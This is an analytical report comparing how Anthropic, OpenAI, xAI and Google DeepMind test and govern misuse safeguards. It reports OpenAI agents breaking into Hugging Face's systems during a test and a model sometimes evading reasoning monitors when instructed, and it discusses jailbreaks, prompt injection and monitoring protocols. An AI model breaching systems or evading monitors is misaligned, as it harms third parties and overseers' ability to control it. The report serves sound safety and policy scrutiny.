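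The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026). He credits Anthropic with announcing it openly and in advance, and agrees that the older policy led the company to build better safeguards and pushed OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But he argues that people had relied on the promises when making important decisions, and that breaking them makes it harder for developers and governments to believe the next promise, from Anthropic or anyone else. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, holds that specific commitments were the wrong strategy from the start and that ambitious public goals work better.

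Mowshowitz's second objection, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), is that the new document is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, and the main test is whether Anthropic judges an argument to be strong. He also points to a tension between the two columns. If the industry recommendations describe what it takes to keep the world safe, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

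Anthropic's collective-action argument is strongest where safety measures are a heavy burden, such as a pause of several months or security against foreign intelligence services, and much weaker for the safeguards discussed here. A company won't lose its place at the frontier by refusing one request in 2,000, and Anthropic has kept its classifiers. The policy change therefore matters less for protection against novices than the headlines suggested, but it matters more for models that could help experts, because the safeguards they need may be slow and costly to build and Anthropic has not promised to wait for them.

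The critics are also right that outsiders who think the safeguards are inadequate can no longer say that Anthropic has broken a rule. Under the new policy, they can say only that they find Anthropic's argument weak.

### What the new reports and tests have added

The second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not been running on conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic deployed its first models with these classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on contractor conversations, of which there were 133 million, until April 2026. No jailbreak test would have found this failure, because the contractors had no classifiers to bypass.

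The model's own refusals would still have applied to the 133 million conversations, which were not necessarily dangerous. The 2025 standard also allowed lighter safeguards for people whom Anthropic had vetted and was monitoring, so how serious the lapse was depends on how carefully the company vetted and monitored them. The lapse does show that a figure such as one vulnerability in 1,700 hours describes the classifiers only where they are switched on, so a useful safeguard report would state what share of traffic each layer covers.

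Anthropic's disclosure of the gap also counts in favour of the Risk Reports. The current policy requires each report to discuss noteworthy cases in which the company's practice departed from what it had described earlier. The disclosure came about four months after the gap closed, too late to help anyone relying on the safeguards at the time, but a report written once at a model's release could not have included it.

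Anthropic has also tried to improve its testing. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that the policy requires, included an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed what the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty could find together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed this goal in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 target. It compared an automated red-teaming system with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September. Anthropic (2026) reports that the automated system matched or beat the best bounty entry in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers.

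This result measures the attacker's skill rather than the strength of the defence. If the automated system matched the best human entry, that could mean that both broke the classifier completely or that both got almost nothing. If it did much better than the humans, the classifiers were weaker than the bounty had suggested. The result helps safety because Anthropic can now run such tests on every new classifier without waiting for volunteers, and can train against what it finds. It also makes a bounty programme that found little weaker evidence of robustness, since an automated system may find attacks that the participants missed.

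In two outside tests, Claude Fable 5 withstood known jailbreak techniques but not a skilled team that could invent new ones. FAR.AI, a non-profit, reports in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that 1,500 attacks assembled from publicly documented techniques produced no universal jailbreak. It calls its test "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the test checks for resistance to known techniques. In the test that CNAS describes, the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke the same model within hours in single-turn conversations. Its experts could invent new techniques and adjust them as they went. Anthropic's level 3 threat model concerns attackers with a catalogue of known methods and some money, so it would cover the skilled team's methods only if the team published them.

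### Redaction and outside review

Anthropic withholds some of what it knows about its safeguards. It says it redacts parts of the Roadmap to avoid helping attackers and to protect intellectual property (Anthropic, 2026). The concern about attackers is reasonable, because someone who knew which patterns the monitors search for, how many flagged messages lead to a ban and how soon the company patches a jailbreak could plan around all three.

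But readers can judge a claim of robustness without most of this. They need to know how many people attacked the system, for how long and with what skills, how many questions the test contained, what share of those questions a jailbreak had to get answered to count as universal, who graded the answers, and how often the safeguards block legitimate work in the same field. These facts describe the test and reveal little about the defence. Anthropic's classifier papers include many of them, which suggests that the company doesn't consider them dangerous to publish.

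Bad test results are harder to publish safely than good ones. Reporting that testers found one serious vulnerability in 1,700 hours might discourage an attacker, but reporting that they needed only forty minutes would encourage one. A developer therefore has a safety reason to withhold the same results that would embarrass it, and readers can't tell which motive led it to do so. Delaying publication would solve part of the problem, because once the developer has replaced the classifier that was tested, the forty-minute result is much more useful to the public than to an attacker.

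A dispute about another section of the August report shows how much a redaction can hide. The public version said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of AI progress "by less than a factor of 2", and Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR read the unredacted version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. "No universal jailbreak found" is just as imprecise, since it could describe a system that nobody came near to breaking or one that failed on seven questions out of eight.

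Under the current policy, Anthropic must acknowledge each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. It shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misled readers. Before July, the policy promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, so this check has weakened somewhat as the company has tried to protect its most sensitive information.

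Outside review would be a stronger check, because a reviewer can see the details without publishing them. Under the policy's full procedure, reviewers receive everything the company can legally share. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They publish their view of the reasoning, any disagreements, and their judgment of whether the redactions were justified. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns the February report, gives some idea of what this involves. It drew on five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

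Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the report is "significantly redacted", so that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions, and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The second condition doesn't depend on weapons capabilities. A model could therefore give experts substantial help with a pathogen, and the public report could redact the description of its safeguards, without the policy requiring anyone outside the company to check them. The trust can ask for a review in such a case but doesn't have to. METR's two reviews covered automated research but not the misuse safeguards.

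The condition may soon apply for other reasons. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. The rule for outside review refers to models that cross the threshold, so it isn't clear whether the next Risk Report must have outside review. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, called for laws requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in AI companies. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is one of the two people who decide under its current policy whether its safeguards are good enough.

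## OpenAI: Safeguards Reports under the Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves the final decision about safeguards to the chief executive or a delegate and divides the evidence for that decision into two documents. OpenAI uses the first, a Capabilities Report containing the results of the dangerous-capability tests, to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The second, a Safeguards Report, lists the ways a particular release could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, describes how well those safeguards work, estimates the remaining risk and notes any gaps in the information. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

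The Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes existing ways to cause severe harm significantly easier, and it then needs safeguards before release. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of way to cause severe harm, and it then needs safeguards during development as well.

Before version 2 of the framework, OpenAI reran its capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, an approach it now calls "flawed". Bowen and colleagues' "post-mitigation" test has a similar weakness when it uses only plain requests. Under version 2, OpenAI instead chooses how to measure each safeguard and sets an "efficacy threshold" for it.

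The framework doesn't specify those thresholds. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the test is whether OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group is confident that they do. The group considers how capable the model is, what harm it could cause, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new version is clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that the sections on safeguards say almost nothing about the level of assurance required, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could answer this objection without changing the framework, by publishing the thresholds it set for each release.

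### Three claims about malicious users

OpenAI can make three kinds of claim about malicious users, and at least one of them must cover every plausible known route to severe harm.

| Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users can't get the dangerous help out of the model | Red-teamers' success for a given amount of resources; jailbreaks seen in earlier releases; results of bounties and benchmarks |
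| Usage monitoring | OpenAI stops or catches misusers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Precision and recall of the monitors; reviewers' response times; time taken to patch a new jailbreak; testers' success at opening accounts undetected |
| Trust-based access | The people with access won't use it to cause severe harm | Gradual release to wider groups, with close monitoring for abuse |

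Some of this evidence would be very informative if OpenAI published it. Red-teamers' success with a given amount of resources is close to what Clymer and colleagues' curves measure. Knowing how long it takes to patch a jailbreak would make the UK institute's search times much easier to interpret.

But the list is illustrative, and none of the evidence on it is mandatory. OpenAI could justify one release with jailbreak tests and another with identity checks. This flexibility is reasonable, since a version for vetted laboratories needs different protection from a public chatbot. However, two Safeguards Reports may then have no measure in common.

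The monitoring claim also depends on how many people OpenAI employs to review what its monitors flag. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of those (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch nine or ten harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, would be under 1%. With too few reviewers, even a monitor with excellent recall could leave dangerous users active for weeks.

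### Who decides and what the public sees

OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. The group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the decision. They can decide without waiting for the group, which the framework says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The board's powers are a stronger formal check than the advisory group, whose members are appointed by the person they advise, but the board has to learn of a problem before it can act.

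The staff who produce the evidence matter too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability results and its reasons for deploying the model. For models above the High threshold, it also promises to publish "information about safeguards", which it may redact or summarise. The full Safeguards Report goes to the advisory group, and the public gets a selection from it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* overstated this commitment when it reported that the company would release Safeguards Reports publicly with each new model. Outside testing of safeguards happens only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and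 good testers are available.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but the document doesn't quantify those levels and again makes consulting outside experts optional.

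The more useful addition is a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. For example, if a justification assumed that OpenAI patches jailbreaks within a day, OpenAI should reconsider its decision if a jailbreak stayed open for a month. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. The first rule matters more for safeguards than the six-month check, because attackers keep learning, so safeguards can weaken even while capabilities stay the same.

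### The figures for recent models

OpenAI first treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026 and says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since. Outside testers still found universal jailbreaks, as the UK institute did for GPT-5.5 in April.

OpenAI's own testing also found universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two changes for the next model, GPT-5.6. The company added classifiers that read the model's internal activations for signs of cyber misuse, and it improved its "coverage over universal jailbreaks found through intensive automated red-teaming". *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of jailbreaks, how long the search took, or what share of requests each one unlocked. It also doesn't make clear whether any of them worked on the released system or only on earlier versions. Better coverage could mean anything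 from blocking a few more of them to blocking them all.

The same post has the clearest comparison between two models. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. The failure rate fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. The figures seem to describe the model alone, since OpenAI offers them as evidence for its refusal training. Classifiers and account bans should make a real attacker's task harder, but OpenAI doesn't say in the post by how much.

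The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests of the model without its production safeguards. One test uses a fixed set of attacks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by other AI systems that were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the test shows whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it saw in training.

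This design makes older models look worse than they are, as OpenAI acknowledges in the card. Suppose two models each independently fail against 20% of all possible attacks. If a tester keeps only the attacks that broke the older model, that model scores 0% on the resulting test and the newer one scores 80%. Astra's lead over its predecessors on this test therefore partly reflects how OpenAI chose the questions. The same may be true of the comparison between 59% and 91.5%, depending on how OpenAI built that set.

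A second test uses adaptive attackers, which read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. Astra withstands a budget of n attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measure is the complement of the attack success rate, with n in place of k, and is more realistic for a determined attacker. OpenAI reports that Astra also improved on earlier models in this test, against attackers quite different from those it had trained against. This result is better evidence of general robustness than the result on the fixed set, because adaptive attackers can respond to Astra's own weaknesses.

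The card's highest scores come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model working for an honest user. Resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. These figures are averages per query and concern a different attacker, so comparing 99.79% with 91.5% doesn't show that Astra is better protected against injected instructions than against misuse.

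Comparisons between cards are even less reliable. OpenAI dropped two earlier prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. For the same reason, it had already switched other safety tests to harder conversations drawn from real use. It also changes its policies, graders and datasets over time, and sometimes reports results for a later version of an old model than the one it launched. OpenAI warns in the card that scores it doesn't reprint from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable". A sound comparison of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra uses results from one test that OpenAI ran on all three, such as the fixed set in the Astra card, and takes into account which models the attacks were written to beat.

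Astra is also available in several configurations. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more, while a small group of testers, and later members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, get more of its cyber capabilities. A refusal rate measured on one version is therefore weak evidence about the others. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). *Path to Astra* likewise predicts more "friction" than the company ultimately intends, but gives no false-positive rate to show how much.

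### A Critical model under the old framework

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, for its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Under Version 2 of the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in Version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

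The update didn't come in time for Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the Critical level for the model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework with help from outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. It released Astra two days later.

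It is harder to say whether OpenAI halted development. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. After 7 August, it suspended Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements, but other Astra training continued. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

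OpenAI can fairly argue that it followed the purpose of the rule. It determined that a Critical model needed protection against both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself, and it delayed the release until it believed the protection was adequate. But a standard written in advance is valuable because the company can't adjust it to suit the model it wants to release. For Astra, OpenAI developed the safeguards, decided what they had to achieve and judged the result within a few weeks, while a finished product was waiting to be released.

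Under the new requirements, monitors check all of Astra's internal work with tools and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* called the 20% the only number anyone could hold the company to. But it's a poor measure of safety, because a monitor that uses a lot of computing power can still miss an attack. The deadlines are more useful, since an auditor could check whether OpenAI meets them.

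The Next Web also reports that no monitoring was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. This is the same kind of failure as Anthropic's missing classifiers on contractor conversations. OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in. This is plausible, but it also shows that a safeguard's test results matter little where the safeguard is not switched on. Monitoring is also limited in what it can prove. The Astra card reports that when OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded.

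OpenAI seems not to have published a new version of the framework by the start of December. Its latest account of its practice, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations. Version 2 makes the group responsible for reviewing every release the framework covers, so the new wording could weaken this requirement, or it could refer to earlier stages that version 2 mostly left out.

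### When a rival releases an unguarded model

Version 2 lets OpenAI change its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

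The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can easily use another. The Frontier Model Forum describes a choice between measuring risk against a fixed historical baseline and measuring what a model adds to existing risk. It notes that a fixed baseline is clear and consistent but could handicap a careful developer when others proceed with weaker safeguards. In the invented example, the assistant's safeguards cut the expected damage from £57 million a year to £14 million. If a rival gave away an equally capable assistant with no safeguards, attackers would use that one, and the damage would stay near £57 million despite the first company's safeguards, which would mostly inconvenience honest users.

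But every developer can make the same argument. Once two companies offer unguarded models, each can truthfully say that its own safeguards wouldn't reduce the damage while the other's model remains unguarded. One company's lapse could therefore become permanent, and the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old requirements if the rival improves. The promise to remain more protective than the rival is also weak when the rival has no safeguards, which is the case that matters most, because any safeguard would satisfy it.

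The conditions are also hard to check. OpenAI would need to compare its safeguards with a competitor's, even though it warns readers against comparing many of the scores in its own successive system cards. Public acknowledgement is the most valuable condition because it would at least let outsiders challenge the comparison. But the Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI formally using the clause or publicly acknowledging the influence.

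The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent clause, so if OpenAI lowered its requirements in response to a rival, it would still have to keep the remaining risk of any model covered by that document acceptable. How much this constrains OpenAI depends on what the company considers acceptable.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, OpenAI now proposes common standards under which every developer would have to prove its safeguards adequate before its models passed a set capability limit. OpenAI argues that careful companies would then not be at a competitive disadvantage, and cites its own costly pause in training, made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Common standards would address the cause of that disadvantage, whereas the rival-release clause only responds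 to it. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and without enforcement the developer with the weakest safeguards could decline to take part.

### Models that users can download

Most of the evidence in a Safeguards Report is irrelevant to a model whose weights anyone can download, because OpenAI no longer controls how people run it. The Preparedness Framework therefore treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can require new reports, and says capability testers should fine-tune such a model, as an attacker would.

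OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, two models it released for download in August 2025. It trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then measured its capabilities and concluded that even this version stayed below the High threshold. In Bowen and colleagues' scheme, the release therefore depended on the model's limited dangerous capabilities, and its refusal rate hardly mattered.

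This kind of test is the right one for open weights, but its result can go out of date. Under the framework, any single measurement of capability is a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. OpenAI can respond by strengthening the safeguards on a hosted model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. For an open model, a result just below the threshold should therefore count as a failure. A useful report would state how far below the threshold the most dangerous version tested fell, and how much computing power, data and expertise went into making it.

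OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned model with other open models and found that it added little to the biological capabilities already available. This is a form of the rival-release argument and has the same weakness. Even if each new open model adds only a little to those capabilities, the total increase over many releases can be large.

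## xAI and Google DeepMind: a numerical refusal limit and a case-by-case review

OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard but doesn't have to publish it. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did publish one. In December 2025, its condition for releasing a model was that the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind's framework has no such number, and an internal body decides for each model whether the safeguards are good enough. The contrast didn't last, because xAI dropped its limit in June 2026. (The company now trades as SpaceXSI, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), but its June framework still carries the name xAI.)

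### The limit of 1 in 20

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December, set a condition of "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The queries came from xAI's internal benchmark of restricted and harmless questions, developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

xAI restricted questions that would help with particular steps towards a weapon. These included planning one, getting around controls on supplies and equipment, obtaining dangerous pathogens or chemicals, and carrying out certain laboratory work on pathogens that infect animals. Filters looked for these topics in conversations and replaced the answer with a short refusal. Biology was a natural place to start. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company named the model's expert-level biology, which significantly exceeded human expert baselines, as its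 area of highest concern.

The limit didn't cover nuclear or radiological weapons, where xAI judged the risk acceptable, partly because governments control the materials tightly. It also didn't cover cyberattacks, where xAI relied on ordinary refusals because outside testers had found Grok less capable than a human professional.

xAI also did not mention jailbreaks in the limit. It promised separately to keep evaluating and improving Grok's resistance to them, but set no threshold for that resistance. A model could therefore meet the limit when tested only on plain questions. xAI ran the test itself and did not specify in the framework the number of questions, the number of tries at each, or who graded the answers.

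Exceptions loosened the limit further. Grok could answer restricted questions from vetted users, or when the information was easy to find online, so the result depended partly on what xAI considered easy to find. xAI also thought a release's benefits could conceivably outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. It could have cited that provision to release a model that failed to meet the limit.

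### What the model cards report

xAI publishes refusal results in its model cards, but they mostly measure something other than the limit. The main chat test uses an internal set of requests that violate xAI's safety policy, and another model judges whether Grok helped. The figures below come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). A range means that two versions of the model scored differently.

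| Share of harmful requests that Grok helped with | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat requests | 5–7% | 0% |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0–2% | 1–2% |
| With a jailbreak in the system's instructions | 0–2% | 0% |
| Tasks for an AI agent (AgentHarm benchmark) | 4–14% | 30% |

Grok 4.1 helped with 2% of requests that came with a jailbreak and 7% of those that came without one. Perhaps the jailbreaks were familiar ones that made the harmful intent easier to spot. Whatever the reason, an attacker would drop the jailbreak and ask plainly, so 7% is the relevant figure.

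The chat test behind the 7% isn't restricted to biology and chemistry, so the result doesn't show that Grok 4.1 exceeded the limit. The closest published measure is the share of restricted requests that the input filter missed, which was 3% for biology and 0% for chemistry. When testers added text designed to mislead the filter, it missed 20% for biology and 12% for chemistry. Grok can still refuse a request that the filter misses, so these figures are upper bounds on the share it answers. On plain questions, Grok 4.1 appears to have been within the limit that xAI published in December. When the misleading text was added, it would have met the limit for biology only if the model itself refused more than three quarters of the requests that the filter missed.

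The AgentHarm result got worse while the chat results improved. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes this benchmark as a measure of how often a model completes malicious multi-step tasks. Grok 4.20's rate of 30% is six times the limit for biology and chemistry questions, but no limit applied to these tasks. xAI noted that the model refused most of them and said it would explore further protections, such as real-time monitoring.

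### What a sample of 100 can show

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 restricted questions and it answers two. The measured rate is 2%, comfortably below 5%. But another 100 questions of the same kind might have produced one answer or six, so the true rate could be higher. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

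Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.02 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 7%. Since it includes rates above 5%, the test can't show that the model is within the limit. If the model answered five questions out of 250, the measured rate would still be 2%, but the upper end of the interval would be 4.6%. If the model answered none, 73 questions would be enough to bring the upper end just below 5%.

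Sample size matters even more if a company simply compares the measured rate with the limit. A model that truly answers 6% of restricted questions has about a 28% chance of passing by answering four or fewer out of 100. If the company is allowed to retest the model with new questions, the model has a 62% chance of passing at least once in three tests. A numerical limit therefore needs a minimum sample size and a rule about retests, and xAI's framework had neither.

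The interval is also valid only if the questions are a random sample of what attackers would ask. If the benchmark leaves out a route to a weapon, adding more questions of the same kind will narrow the interval without correcting for the omission.

### Why a low average can hide a universal jailbreak

The more serious problem is that an answer rate is an average, and attackers don't choose their methods at random. For example, a test might combine 50 jailbreaks with 20 restricted questions, for 1,000 prompts. If 49 of the jailbreaks never work and one works on all 20 questions, the model answers 2% of the prompts, and the upper bound of the Wilson interval is about 3%. The model passes easily, even though anyone who learns the one working jailbreak can get an answer to every question.

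Another model might also answer 2% of the prompts but have no universal jailbreak, because its 20 failures are spread across 20 jailbreaks that each work on one question. Reporting the highest success rate of any single jailbreak would distinguish the two models, since that rate would be 100% for the first and 5% for the second.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

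### xAI drops the number

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, omits the numerical refusal limit, the list of restricted steps and the names of the benchmarks. xAI now promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a margin of safety. The decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the evaluations were.

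The new text is better in other respects. xAI's earlier policy was one of three, among the twelve METR surveyed in December 2025, that didn't commit to when or how often to evaluate models. xAI now promises a full assessment at least once a year. It treats cyberattacks as a core risk and tests its models against public and unpublished jailbreaks in that area. It also counts red-teaming by human experts as evidence. These tests could reveal much more about Grok's safeguards than the old answer rate did. But xAI has not committed to any particular result on them, so an outsider can't tell what result would stop a release.

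The company has also become more concerned about refusing too much. In a post about biology tests run by LatchBio, SpaceXAI, as xAI then called itself, said it considers refusing routine biological work as serious a risk as helping with misuse. That position is defensible, since refusals can slow down the people who detect outbreaks. The old limit did not address this risk, because xAI set no maximum for how many of the harmless questions in its benchmark Grok could refuse.

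### How Google DeepMind judges safeguards

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is built around Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one when, without safeguards, it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the level when it could help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

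Once a model reaches such a level for misuse, Google develops safeguards and tests them with methods such as automated evaluations and red-teaming. It then writes a residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and adds a safety case. Before any external release, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. The safeguards are adequate if the evidence suggests they have reduced the added likelihood of harm from the release to an acceptable level.

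Google doesn't define "acceptable", and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. It does list what an assessment could consider:

- how well the safeguards work, including refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks
- how likely misuse is, how likely attackers are to get around the safeguards, and what would follow
- how widely Google will offer the model
- whether other companies offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards
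- how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and how severe the results were

The last two considerations can make a release acceptable without any improvement in the safeguards. Google can take rivals into account in any assessment and doesn't have to announce it, unlike OpenAI under its rival-release clause. Past misuse is also a weak predictor of rare disasters. Few people may have tried to build a weapon with AI because earlier models weren't much help, and that could change with the model under review.

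Google applies these safeguard requirements to misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff.

### What changed in April 2026

Google DeepMind already reviewed safety cases before external launches under version 3.0 of its framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". A model that reaches one of these lower levels needs a residual risk assessment, but not a safety case. Google set one of these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another for models whose stealth and situational awareness might let them undermine human control. It also raised the recommended protection against model theft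 to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Google therefore now has to examine safeguards earlier. But for weapons, the two levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that Google doesn't explain how these differ in practice. Whether a model needs a safety case depends on this distinction, so people outside the company can't tell where the requirement begins.

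The newsletter, written by staff at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the revision overall but calls the new governance section thin. Google says it has assigned responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns. It doesn't identify who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. It may involve outside experts but doesn't commit to doing so in any particular circumstances.

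### What Google publishes

Google publishes more than its framework requires. The framework's disclosure section mainly covers what Google shares with governments. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google aims to tell the appropriate authorities, and may include test results and its plans for safeguards. But on its *Frontier Safety* page, Google says it publishes full evaluation results and mitigation plans in its safety reports, with summaries in the model cards.

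Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes estimates of harm as "highly uncertain" because historical data are scarce, but Google still finds them useful for deciding which scenarios deserve attention. Clymer and colleagues' safety case relies on such estimates more heavily, using them to determine whether the company can release its assistant. Google's approach avoids false precision, but it leaves readers without an estimate to compare with a limit.

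The reports have become very long. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced on 30 September 2026, has a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz approved of this split but found the safety report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also found that Google changed which older models it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead. According to the model card, red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Google evidently has pass marks for some tests, but readers who don't know what they are learn little from being told that the model passed.

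### A number or a judgement

The best argument for a numerical limit is that a company can fail to meet it. Employees can point to a bad result, and a regulator with access to the questions can repeat the test. A numerical limit also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standard. Anyone who compares xAI's two frameworks can see that the limit was removed, whereas Google could accept twice as much risk next year without changing the text of its framework.

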